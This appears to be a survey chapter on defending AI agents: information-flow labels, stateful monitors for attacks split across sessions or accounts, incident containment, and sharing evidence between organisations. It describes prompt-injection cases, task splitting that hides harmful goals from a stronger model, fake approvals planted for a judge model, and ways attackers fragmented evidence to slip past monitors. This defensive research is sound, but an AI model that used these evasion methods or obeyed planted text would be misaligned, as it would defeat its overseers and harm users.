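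Li and colleagues' tests of PACE show how much cautious labelling can reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. PACE makes two main checks before a tool call. The path check looks for any recorded route by which outside text or secret data could have reached a call with unsafe effects. The effect check ignores such routes and tests whether the user's own request authorises what the call would do. The researchers switched the parts on and off in 1,167 test cases with one small model, Qwen-3.8-27B. Each cell below gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of tasks the agent completed, on AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn.

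| Parts in use | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 / 76.8 | 25.0 / 66.7 |
| Path check only | 0.0 / 13.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Effect check only | 0.0 / 64.6 | 1.7 / 36.7 |
| All parts | 0.0 / 67.2 | 0.0 / 33.3 |

The path check stopped every attack on these two benchmarks, but on AgentDyn it also kept the agent from completing any task. The effect check stopped nearly as many attacks and left the agent far more useful, but it can't stop a harmful action that the user's request authorises.

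Developers have tried two ways around label creep. One is to keep outside text away from the model that makes the decisions. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, does this by storing a tool's result under a name such as "result 1". The main model can pass "result 1" to another tool without reading it, so its context stays trusted. This is enough for a task like "forward the sales report to the accountant", where the steps are the same whatever the report contains, but not for "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", where the agent must read the list to choose its steps.

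For such tasks, FIDES can have a second model read the hidden text. That model has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker can't fit a new instruction into a yes-or-no answer, but can still influence which answer the second model gives.

The other way is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and pass on only their labels. Fewer labels spread, but each estimate can be wrong. If the software wrongly estimates that Ana's record did not influence the reply, it removes the label and the reply goes out.

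*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, one way to make such an estimate. NeuroTaint looks for text from an outside source in the details of a later tool call, first as an exact copy, then as a partial copy, then as a passage with a similar meaning. If it finds no match, it replaces the source with neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call.

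This last step is for cases like a fake policy email that tells an agent to forward all mail to a certain address. The agent then forwards ordinary customer messages, which contain nothing from the policy email, so comparing texts would find no connection. But the step's result is a model's opinion about what another model would have done. Cai, Wen and Tang say that its confidence score is self-reported and shouldn't be read as a calibrated probability.

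### How five designs compare

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also keeps outside text away from the planning model. That model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and the software checks where the data in each tool call came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that Python features such as error handling make strong guarantees about information flow hard to prove, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

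*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which protects private records from people who try to persuade an agent to reveal them. FlowSeal checks every outgoing message or edit. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient is not already approved or banned, it uses a separate model to check whether the text reveals any of those records.

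The table brings together the main results for all five designs. The figures come from different tests, so the rows don't form a ranking.

| Design | Guarantee | Result against attacks | Tasks completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Outside text doesn't reach the planning model | 0.3% to 36% succeeded on AgentDojo, depending on the model | 35% to 60%, against 63% to 76% without a defence | Plans must fit a restricted language |
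| FIDES | The software enforces the label rules whatever the model does | None succeeded on AgentDojo with suitable rules | 8% more than a basic agent under the same kind of rules, with GPT-4o | About 6% fewer tasks when the rules are off |
| NeuroTaint | None, since it audits finished runs | Found 93.5% of flows from outside text to sensitive tools; flagged 8% of harmless runs | Unaffected | 0.25 seconds per unit of execution; about 457 tokens per question about influence |
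| PACE | Certified version only: no recorded path from outside text or secrets to an unsafe effect | 0% to 8% succeeded on AgentDojo | 60% to 75%, at most 3 points below no defence | Someone must describe each tool's effects in advance |
| FlowSeal | No protected record reaches an unauthorised person unless the checking model errs | 0% to 3.3% of private items leaked | 72.4%, against 75.9% for the best defence that uses only a prompt | An extra model call for some messages |

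The CaMeL figures come from Li and colleagues, who were testing a competing system. In their test, CaMeL also completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with two of the three models. They tested FIDES on WASP, a set of web tasks, and attacks succeeded more often with FIDES than with no defence (for example, 40% against 19% with Qwen). Refusing calls shouldn't make attacks succeed more often, so the labels or rules probably didn't fit the benchmark. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES also lets attacks through when its rules are off. An operator therefore can't assume that such a system works once it is installed, and somebody has to write suitable rules for every tool.

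PACE comes with a proof, but it applies to a stricter version than the one Li and colleagues tested. The tested version can restore a call that the path check has blocked if the effect check approves it, which is largely how it completes so many tasks. On the 1,167 cases in the earlier table, it still completed only half as many AgentDyn tasks as an undefended agent, but it lost at most three points on the full benchmarks. In a separate test, an adaptive attacker reached none of 30 goals, compared with 21 of 30 without a defence. All 30 goals lay outside what the user had authorised, so the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker misuses authority the agent has.

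NeuroTaint did far better than FIDES on its developers' own benchmark, which has 200 runs where outside text influenced a sensitive call and 200 where it didn't. FIDES flagged 108 of the first group and 106 of the second, no better than chance. But FIDES is designed to treat any route from an outside source to a sensitive tool as a risk, while the benchmark tests whether anything actually travelled along the route. On an older benchmark of unsafe actions, the two systems scored almost the same.

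NeuroTaint saves its labels along with anything the agent writes to memory, so a stranger's text is still labelled untrusted when the agent recalls it days later. Every design that uses labels needs this feature.

Shim and colleagues, who developed FlowSeal, give the clearest example of a leak that comparing texts would miss. An attacker shares a page that mixes true and invented facts about someone's health and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing secret, but the attacker learns that the remaining facts are true. This attack and two others extracted between 44% and 76% of the private items from an agent whose prompt contained a strict procedure for obtaining consent. In a test of the deletion attack on an agent using real Gmail and Notion accounts, the agent leaked 34.7% of the items with an earlier defence and none with FlowSeal.

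FlowSeal doesn't replace the other designs because it leaves prompt injection out of scope. The FlowSeal paper also claims that FIDES leaves all enforcement to the language model, which contradicts Costa and colleagues' description of a separate policy engine.

All five designs still require judgement. FIDES relies on people to write suitable rules, PACE on complete descriptions of what each tool does, and FlowSeal and NeuroTaint on a model's estimate of influence. The most dependable use is probably a narrow one that doesn't require estimating influence. As in the example with Max and Ana, the shop can label customer records by owner, give each email its own session and check every outgoing reply.

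### Use in products

All five designs began as research systems, and it is unclear whether any widely used agent product enforces such labels by default. FIDES comes from developers at Microsoft, and Shim and colleagues describe it as a notebook (a document that combines code and explanation) built on Microsoft Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The notebook can show developers how the method works, but it doesn't protect anyone who uses the toolkit without it. NeuroTaint is a small library that developers can add to agents built with LangChain or LangGraph, and it only reports what has already happened.

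If a supplier claims to offer information-flow control, the buyer can ask who sets the labels, whether they stay attached when an agent saves data to memory or passes it to another agent, and which tool calls the software will block. The buyer can then repeat the Max and Ana test with two fake customers. If Max receives Ana's address, either the labels are wrong or nothing enforces them.

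## Detecting harm that no single step or account shows

A provenance graph connects events that share an identifier in the logs, but an attacker who divides a task among several accounts may leave no identifier that links them. Suppose the imaginary shop grants ten customers a €40 refund each for a broken parcel. Every request is ordinary and within the rules. If one person opened all ten accounts, the shop has lost €400 to a fraud that doesn't appear in any single email, tool call or session.

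A local monitor evaluates one message, step or session at a time, so it would let all ten requests through. A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier steps, sessions or accounts and evaluates it together.

### The limit on a local monitor

*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) proves a limit on how well any local monitor can detect an attack divided into fragments, such as messages or tool results. The limit depends on how different the fragments look from harmless traffic.

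Total variation measures how much harmful fragments differ from harmless ones. It is the largest difference, across all properties a monitor could check, however complicated, between the share of harmful fragments with a property and the share of harmless ones with it. If 7% of harmful fragments and 5% of harmless ones contain a web address, and no other property separates them better, the total variation is 0.02. A value of 0 means the two kinds look exactly alike, and 1 means a monitor could always tell them apart.

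If the total variation is at most ε, then for every local monitor

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ ε.

A monitor can respond only to what it observes. Flagging an observation widens the gap between the rates at which the monitor flags harmful and harmless fragments if and only if that observation is more common among harmful fragments. The best possible monitor therefore flags all such observations and no others. Its gap equals the total variation distance between the distributions of observations from harmful and harmless fragments, so a more capable model can't do better with the same observations.

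With ε = 0.02, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless fragments can catch at most 5% + 2% = 7% of harmful ones, compared with 5% if it flagged fragments at random.

Detection is still limited if the monitor raises an alarm when any fragment looks suspicious. It could catch at most 3 × 7% = 21% of attacks split into three fragments. If its errors are independent, it would also flag 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% of harmless sets of three fragments and 64% of harmless 20-step runs.

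### How the limit appears in experiments

Hu and Wang tested a trained injection detector that comes with the AgentDojo benchmark. They scored it by AUROC, the measure also used in the kernel-log study. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| What the monitor judged | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Single fragments that still looked suspicious | 0.82 to 0.84 |
| Single fragments that looked like ordinary tool output | about 0.50 |
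| The ordinary-looking fragments joined into one text | about 0.50 |
| Whether the ordinary-looking fragments fit together into one object | 1.000 |

The detector still worked when the attack was divided, but failed when the fragments also looked ordinary. Giving it more text at once didn't help. Only a check designed to find the connection between fragments restored detection.

In another test, a monitor trained only on harmless traffic scored 0.874 on average when applied to the agents' combined output. This is promising because defenders rarely have examples of the next attack, but the monitor is far from ready for use. It caught only 25% of attacks at a false-positive rate of about 5%, and 6% at a rate of about 1%. It worked by detecting the structure of program code. When the harmless traffic also contained code, a monitor of this kind scored 0.090, so it nearly always rated the harmless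 code as more suspicious than the attack. On a harmful instruction in plain language, the score was 0.406.

The 0.874 result is also weaker evidence for combining fragments than it seems. Hu and Wang report in an appendix that a simple check for code in each fragment scored 1.000 in the same test, so a local monitor could have caught those attacks. The AgentDojo test supports their argument better.

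The researchers also tried to stop attacks while agents were running. With one model, a monitor that read every fragment stopped none of 50 attacks. The AgentDojo detector stopped 10 when it read the whole run, and a language model asked to work out the hidden content stopped 6. The only monitor that stopped all 50 had been told how the content was disguised, which a real defender would seldom know.

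The proof holds for any attack whose fragments look ordinary enough, but the main experiments cover a narrow case in which three fragments from one episode combine into program code. They don't show how often real attackers manage to make every fragment look ordinary.

### Adding up weak evidence across accounts

The limit applies to each fragment separately, but small differences can add up across many fragments. Suppose a monitor counts web addresses in 500 fragments from one source, using the rates in the earlier example. An honest source would have about 25 fragments with an address, and an attacker about 35. If the fragments are independent, flagging every source with 34 or more would catch about 60% of attackers and wrongly flag about 5% of honest sources. An attack in three fragments is too small for this method. The monitor also has to identify which 500 fragments belong together,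 which is difficult if the attacker uses many accounts.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for harm that no single step or account shows. They cite a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets, dividing the work into small tasks that looked like defensive security. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

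To test their monitor, the researchers built an attack in which one model divides a hacking exercise among other agents and describes each part as ordinary engineering. A weak model solved none of the exercises alone, but it solved 37% to 40% of them by delegating to a stronger model that never received the full goal.

Their monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and its conversation, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
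2. Software converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects.
3. The software compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of conversations. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, whichever accounts they came from, and drops exact duplicates.
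5. If the request looks fairly suspicious, or the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a set threshold, a second language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier conversations. It then allows or refuses the request.

Comparing a request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The second model reads only a small share of requests, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

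### Results with 10 and 100 times as much harmless traffic

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attack tasks in harmless traffic from coding agents, web agents and similar systems. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. Both monitors in the table used the same small model as a judge.

| Harmless traffic per harmful conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
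|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times, stricter setting | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times, stricter setting | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At a rate of 1.47%, the monitor wrongly refuses something in 1,470 of every 100,000 harmless conversations. The stricter stateful setting would affect 4,300 and the stricter standard setting 9,010. At the 1.47% rate, adding state catches more campaigns but doesn't reduce the number of honest users refused. Misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred on most services, so nearly everyone refused would be honest.

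The rate could also be higher for people who work in security. According to the second model's instructions, the test policy can block legitimate defensive work, and most of the harmless traffic was ordinary coding and web tasks.

The standard monitor caught more than half of the campaigns even though it judged each conversation separately. This is consistent with Hu and Wang's limit, because a campaign contains many requests and some of them evidently still looked suspicious. An attacker who disguised every request equally well would be harder for both monitors to catch.

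Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its scores and cluster assignments and reset its memory. Changing file names or vocabulary sometimes spread one attack over several clusters, so no cluster collected enough evidence in time. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to draw on several related clusters and to show the second model only the most suspicious evidence.

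In 644 sessions, testers planted fake approvals to mislead the second model, and the monitor caught 528 of them (82%). It also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because testers reused similar wording under new user names. The monitor improved during the exercise, so the results don't measure how well the final version would withstand new attackers. Brown and colleagues say that an attacker who works very hard to disguise the tasks can still hide evidence and partially complete them.

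### Counting what an account has obtained

Clustering similar texts may miss an attack whose parts concern different subjects. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) instead tracks what an account has obtained. Experts list the components that each kind of attack needs. A model then reads the agent's output in each session and marks which of these components it contains. The monitor adds any new ones to the account's list and raises an alarm when the list includes a set share of the components for any one kind of attack. Repeating a session or adding harmless ones doesn't remove components from the list.

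Dividing a harmful request made it more likely to succeed in tests across nine models and two harmful goals. Attackers obtained at least half of what they needed in 18.7% of attempts with a single prompt, 26% with several messages in one conversation, and 37.4% with separate sessions.

A test on 336 scenarios compared three monitors. The one that judged each session alone caught 44.6% of attacks. A monitor that read the 20 most suspicious messages from across all of an account's sessions caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came simply from combining sessions. If half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet caught only about five more than the second monitor.

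Magnet's advantage was clearer when the researchers repeated one session many times. With 25 copies, the 20-message monitor's detection rate fell from 59% to 43%, because duplicates pushed other evidence out of its limited memory. Magnet's rate varied between 62% and 73%.

Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have listed in advance, as Isak and Dressman acknowledge. The shop would have to think of the ten-account refund fraud before it could list its components. Even an honest account's list never gets shorter, so a long-standing customer might eventually collect enough marks to set off an alarm. Isak and Dressman's published tests add harmless sessions to attacks but give no false-alarm rate for honest accounts with long histories.

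### How soon a monitor can flag a run

Even when one run contains all the evidence, an alarm is useful only if it comes before the harm. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which compromised tools deliver parts of a harmful program to several agents. After the agents finish, a component outside them joins the parts and runs the program. The researchers recorded 2,082 runs, averaging 14 steps, across five models and two tool environments, and the attack succeeded in 428 of them.

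Hardly any detector raised an alarm before the first part arrived, since there was nothing to detect. After that, a simple classifier given the run so far flagged 99.5% of successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps remaining. An operator who controls what happens after a run could have stopped nearly all of them. If the agents had joined the parts themselves during the run, the operator might have had no time to react.

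The classifier flagged 1.1% of runs that contained no part of an attack, but 27.6% of all runs that the researchers labelled safe. The safe label includes 553 runs in which parts of an attack arrived but the attack failed. The two rates imply that the classifier flagged about 80% of those runs, and most operators would want to know about them. For honest traffic, 1.1% is the better estimate of the false-alarm rate, or 110 false alarms in 10,000 runs.

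The good detection rate came mainly from parts that were easy to notice. A detector that read only the current step caught between 93.7% and 100% of successful attacks, so the earlier steps added little. When the parts looked more like ordinary writing, detection fell to 65.2% for a detector that read the whole run so far and 77.8% for one that read only the current step. When the researchers also withheld the length of each tool result, the rates fell to 44.4% and 30.4%, respectively. Reading the whole run helped overall only when the most obvious clues were gone, and even then consistently in only one of the two tool environments.

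General-purpose monitors did badly. AgentDoG, a model trained to recognise unsafe agent behaviour, flagged 91.8% of all runs. The agents behaved normally at every step, so it had no unusual behaviour to detect.

Monitors that do well on complete runs can do much worse on incomplete ones. *HINTBench* (2026) tests for risks that arise without an attacker. The best model's average F1 score was 80.34 out of 100 on complete runs and 64.43 on runs cut off after the first risky action.

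In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) examined whether a monitor's first alarm is well timed, meaning that it falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completes the attacker's goal. They tested monitors on requests split into harmless-looking parts, with false alarms limited to 10%. Most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of harmful runs, but the first alarm was well timed in only 14% to 50% of harmful runs.

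Nearly all the badly timed alarms were too early. Of 21 that the researchers inspected, only one came before anything harmful had appeared, and preparation triggered many of them. Allowing four messages of leeway raised the share counted as well timed by 14 to 27 percentage points. An early alarm is a problem if it automatically stops a user's work, but it may be useful to a reviewer who is collecting evidence about several accounts.

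The comparison also suggests that a monitor should judge the agent's latest action rather than the intent of the requests. A monitor that judged intent scored 0.960 on divided requests but 0.521 on prompt injection, by the same measure as in the AgentDojo test. A monitor that judged the latest action scored 0.952 and 0.985, respectively. The runs were synthetic, and a single model wrote all of them.

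### Choices for a monitoring team

The shop's ten refund claims illustrate what a team has to decide before it turns on a stateful monitor.

The shop has to choose how long to keep evidence. If it keeps evidence for 30 days, someone who makes one claim every five weeks never has two claims in memory. If it keeps evidence for years, honest customers' claims for unrelated broken parcels add up, and old suspicions continue to count against people. As with the logs, a team can keep a short record of each refund for a long time and delete full conversations sooner. If the shop sets a fixed limit on the amount of evidence, an attacker can fill the memory with repeated messages, as in Isak and Dressman's test.

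The team also has to choose a grouping key, the detail the monitor uses to group events. Grouping by customer account would show ten accounts with one claim each. Grouping by delivery address would show all ten claims together if the parcels went to the same place, but it would also combine the claims of forty households in one block of flats. Grouping by similar wording would mix the ten claims with hundreds of honest complaints, since most people describe a broken parcel similarly.

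Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device fingerprint, login token or internet address, which are harder to change from one account to the next than a user name. They haven't tested which of these keys would work against an attacker who adapts. A shop could require two keys to match before it acts. This would reduce false alarms but let through an attacker who shares only one detail between accounts. None of these keys helps if the attacker spreads the work over companies that don't compare records.

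The alarm threshold should depend partly on how many alarms the staff can read. If the shop has 5,000 conversations a day and staff can review 50 alarms, the monitor can flag at most 1% of conversations. At the 1.47% false-alarm rate in Brown and colleagues' test, the monitor would raise about 74 false alarms a day, and the staff would fall behind.

A threshold that works in one tool environment may fail in another. Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained a classifier in one environment and tested it in a second, then did the reverse, and in one direction its F1 score fell to zero. The classifier still tended to rank attacked runs above safe ones (AUROC 0.864), but the threshold no longer separated the two. The shop therefore has to set the threshold on its own traffic and check it after adding a tool.

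*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) looks for false alarms automatically by finding flagged runs that resemble ones already verified as safe. This might save reviewers time, but the steps of a divided attack are meant to resemble safe ones, so the shop shouldn't let such a tool dismiss an alarm that rests on several accounts.

Then the team has to decide whether an alarm blocks an action or sends it to a person. Blocking is fast but refuses honest customers, and a more careful human review may take too long. If an agent takes five seconds per step and has twelve steps left, the reviewer has one minute. The shop can often avoid this choice by delaying the action. For example, a refund can wait an hour while somebody checks the other accounts. An email containing a customer's record can't be recalled, so a monitor should hold it before the agent sends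 it.

Blocking also achieves little when the agent has already refused, because interrupting the user then prevents no harm. Pramod and colleagues built runs in which the agent refuses as soon as it reaches the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs. Repeated refusals across linked accounts may still be worth recording.

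Comparing accounts also affects the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism over users. Brown and colleagues' system keeps excerpts from conversations and shows them to a model judging another user's request. Magnet could work with a short list of components for each account, which would contain less private text. But a list that links a customer to three of the five components of a fraud is itself sensitive and may be wrong.

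The shop can limit the keys it compares, delete text after a fixed period, restrict who may open a cluster, and let refused customers appeal. Each limit on data removes some evidence, so the team should repeat its detection tests with the limits in place. Stored excerpts are untrusted input, like logs that an agent reads, and text planted by a stranger could influence the second model's decision about an honest customer.

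### How to judge a monitor

The detection rate per message is a poor measure of how well a monitor catches divided attacks. Suppose a tester runs ten campaigns of 20 messages each. A monitor that flags one message in every campaign detects all ten, though its rate per message is only 5%. If another monitor flags only the 20 messages of one campaign, its rate is 10%, but it misses the other nine campaigns. The shop should count the campaigns detected and record how much money or data each campaign obtained before the first alarm.

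A missed campaign has no point of detection, so Brown and colleagues count it at its full length when they measure harmful steps before detection. By this measure, the stateful monitor at its stricter setting allowed 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Part of that difference comes from the stateful monitor missing fewer campaigns.

*StepShield* (2026) calculates the average delay only for runs in which the detector raised an alarm, so a detector that misses the difficult runs could have a better average. The paper accounts for misses by multiplying the detection rate by the share of detections that came in time. For example, if a monitor detects 80% of attacks and half of those detections are in time, it catches 40% of all attacks in time. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which predicts when agents will fail at their tasks, also reports how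 early the first alarm came and how many successful runs triggered a false alarm.

False alarms are easier to judge as a daily number than as a percentage. The shop should also count the honest customers affected, because one false link between accounts can block all the linked accounts at once. A daily number that is low in a quiet week may rise in December, when many more parcels break.

Comparing a monitor with a trivial rule can show whether the monitor detects attacks or just an accident of the test data. On R-Judge, a benchmark of agent runs, Hu and Wang found that a classifier using only the length of each run scored 0.940, nearly as high as one that read the content. When they matched the lengths, the length-only classifier's score fell to chance. An assessor should therefore ask how well a trivial rule does on the same test, and how well the monitor does when it reads only the current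 step.

The hardest test uses people who know how the monitor groups events and can change their approach after each failure. The shop could give testers a copy of its system with 30 fake accounts, a month of simulated traffic and a goal of €400 in improper refunds. The testers would vary the wording, addresses, payment cards and timing. The shop would record how many campaigns reached the goal, how many refunds the agent paid before each alarm, and how many honest claims the monitor delayed each day. It should run the same campaigns against its existing local monitor, adjusted to give the same number of false alarms. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of the stateful monitor may come only from a stricter threshold.

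## Containing an incident and sharing warnings between organisations

An alarm alone does not stop an agent. If a hijacked agent takes 20 actions a minute and an engineer needs 15 minutes to read the alarm and respond, the agent takes 300 actions in the meantime. If software automatically revokes the agent's credentials 30 seconds after the alarm, the agent takes 10 actions.

An intruder can do lasting damage in 15 minutes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* cites a November 2025 attack in which an intruder used a language model to get from leaked credentials to full administrator access to an Amazon cloud account in eight minutes. If an engineer had responded after 15 minutes, the intruder would already have had seven minutes to create new credentials.

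### The order of containment

If the imaginary shop's support agent starts refunding strangers, the staff should take five steps:

1. Revoke the agent's credentials and end its sessions. Anyone with a copy of a key can keep using it after the agent has stopped.
2. Block outbound traffic. The agent still has the customer records it has read, and it could send them to any address that requires no login.
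3. Stop the agent and disable its tools. The staff should freeze the agent instead of deleting it, because its context window may contain the planted instruction.
4. Quarantine its memory and the files it shares with other agents. Otherwise the instruction can reach those agents, or return when the support agent restarts.
5. Trace every message, payment, file and key that left the agent after the attack began. This can take days, so it has to wait until the agent can do no more harm.

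The trace may uncover a second compromised agent, and the staff then repeat the steps for that one.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports concerns from a NIST workshop in May 2026 that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several tools and connected services. An organisation with no other way to stop the agent should still shut it down first.

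The order matters most when people carry out the steps by hand. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance from the SANS Institute and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, under which containment starts on four layers at once. This means revoking credentials and suspending sessions, blocking outgoing traffic, disabling tools and freezing the agent's state, and restricting data while increasing logging. Staff still have to find out which other agents have read a poisoned file.

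Revoking one token may not end an agent's access. *How should organisations respond when privileged agent access must be revoked quickly?*, by NHIMG, a group that specialises in non-human identities, warns that the agent may still hold delegated permissions, cached sessions and plugin credentials. It also advises clearing queued jobs and callbacks, which could resume the task later. Staff then have to replace every other secret the agent could have read, because an intruder may have copied any of them.

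For the 2020 SolarWinds attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommended a different order. Its *Eviction Guidance for Networks* (2021) puts detection and preparation before eviction, because an intruder who has spent months in a network may have several ways back in, and closing one could alert them to the investigation. But with a fast-moving agent, waiting usually does more harm than alerting the attacker. CISA also told some organisations not to discuss their plans on compromised systems. The shop should follow this advice if its agents can read staff email or chat, since a hijacked agent could read the plan to stop it.

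In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, operators should rebuild from verified copies before restarting and check that monitors, logs, traffic limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The shop could send a repaired copy of the agent the original email, then reworded versions.

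### Exposure in minutes and the first month

The SANS and AWS guidance uses a measure called attack surface minutes, which is how long a weakness remains exploitable before controls contain it. The count starts when the weakness appears, even if no attacker has found it. If the shop scanned its agents' permissions once a day, a new weakness would stay open for an average of 12 hours, or 720 minutes, before a scan found it. Even a team that responds to every alarm within 30 seconds could therefore have hundreds of minutes of exposure. The measure is meant to help teams decide when to replace periodic scans with continuous monitoring.

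The guidance also recommends that teams start with their highest-risk agents and collect at least 30 days of normal behaviour before tuning detection rules. An agent taking 20 actions a minute around the clock would take 864,000 actions in that time, but fixed rules can still check each one. Help Net Security notes that default-deny, which refuses any tool call that no rule allows, works while teams are still collecting this baseline.

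During that month, nobody is reliably watching for permitted actions that are unusual for this agent, such as ordinary-sized refunds that go to the wrong people. If someone has already hijacked the agent, the baseline will record the attacker's activity as normal. The shop can reduce both risks by lowering the refund limit for the month and having staff check a random sample of payments.

A baseline can also go out of date. AWS notes that model updates, new prompts and new tools can all change an agent's behaviour. An organisation that makes such a change every few weeks might never have a full month of relevant data, so it can't rely on the baseline alone. Neither Help Net Security nor AWS's *Agentic security* reports a test of the framework, and AWS sells monitoring products that it presents as part of the solution.

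### Stopping a legitimate agent by mistake

The guidance recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. The value of suspending agents automatically depends on how many alarms are real.

Suppose a hijacked agent pays out one €40 refund for every three actions. Automatic revocation that stops it after 10 actions instead of 300 would cut the loss from €4,000 to €120, saving €3,880. If the alarm is false, the agent stops for about 15 minutes while someone checks, which delays about 50 of the day's 5,000 conversations. At €2 per delayed conversation, that costs €100. Automatic revocation saves money overall if more than about one alarm in 40 is real.

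The filter in the earlier calculation, with one correct alert in about 1,100, is far too unreliable to justify an automatic stop. It would also stop the shop's agents more than 300 times a day. The shop could let that filter delay individual payments and reserve automatic revocation for more reliable signals, such as the use of a decoy key. If the agent can leak medical records, the possible harm is much greater, so a lower share of real alarms would justify a stop. A false stop does more harm if people depend on the agent for urgent help.

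Shutting off access by mistake does less harm if the action is narrow and reversible. Google Cloud recommends disabling a suspicious service account (an account that software uses) and deleting it only when that is safe. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) describes a way to delete all of a user's tokens of one type without affecting their other keys.

If the shop stops the agent after it sends a payment but before recording the payment, the restarted agent may pay again. Staff should check unfinished calls with the payment service before restarting the agent. An attacker who learns what triggers the circuit breaker could also set it off repeatedly to keep the agent offline.

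The three US agencies want operators to have a shutdown policy for monitor outages and tampering as well, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Otherwise an attacker could disable the monitor and then act without triggering a shutdown.

### Why no organisation sees the whole chain

Suppose the person behind the ten false refund claims sends one claim to each of ten shops. Each shop sees only one report of a broken parcel. Only someone who can compare the shops' records, perhaps a payment company that serves all ten, could see the pattern.

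Even for one hijacked refund, the evidence is spread across several companies. The email provider has the message, the model provider has the text the model processed, the shop has the tool calls, and the payment company knows where the money went. None of them can reconstruct the attack alone, just as OpenAI and Hugging Face needed each other's findings in July.

Evidence can be just as divided inside one company. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives an illustrative scenario in which one agent's display shows three tools, another's shows four, and no display shows the complete sequence of eleven. At least four tools therefore appear on neither display. A person who approves each agent's work separately never sees what the agents do together. Dividing monitoring between a security team, a product team and a finance department creates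 the same problem, unless their logs share identifiers.

This scenario is a threat description, not a measurement. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to generate about 1,700 possible threats, had a certified practitioner review them, and organised the risks into 193 items. They then scored how well 16 security frameworks covered those items. The highest score, 65.3%, went to the agent security project of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. That percentage is probably the average score divided by the maximum of 3, which would make the average about 1.96, just below the paper's expected minimum of 2. The scores measure coverage, not whether following the frameworks prevents attacks.

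### Ways to join the evidence

| Method | Who would run it | Data it needs | Main objection | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers that work across services | Identity providers and companies that deploy agents | Agent's ID, its owner, who delegated the task | Services could track a customer's agent everywhere; large identity providers could exclude rivals | Identity standards for software, and NIST design principles |
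| Shared indicators and incident reports | Government agencies or industry groups | Receiving accounts, network addresses, skill versions, timelines | Reports could expose customers or trade secrets; firms could use a shared blacklist against rivals | Voluntary US reporting of some agent incidents |
| Scanning and removal in skill registries | Skill marketplaces | Code, instructions, publishers, who installed each skill | Lists of installations reveal what companies use; a marketplace could remove rivals' skills | Some scanning and removal |
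| Monitoring by model providers | Companies that run models for others | Prompts, outputs and tool calls from many customers | Providers would read confidential business, sometimes that of their competitors | Monitoring by individual providers of their own services |

A common identifier would let the ten shops recognise that the same agent had contacted all of them. NIST's ten identity tenets of October 2026 treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards don't fully meet every tenet, and a practice guide with example systems is still to come.

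Companies can already build on SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs, and OAuth, a standard for delegating access. But consumer services still have no settled way to tell a person from that person's agent, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. To limit tracking, an identity provider could give each shop a different identifier for the same agent and link the identifiers only during an investigation. The shops would then depend on the provider to cooperate quickly.

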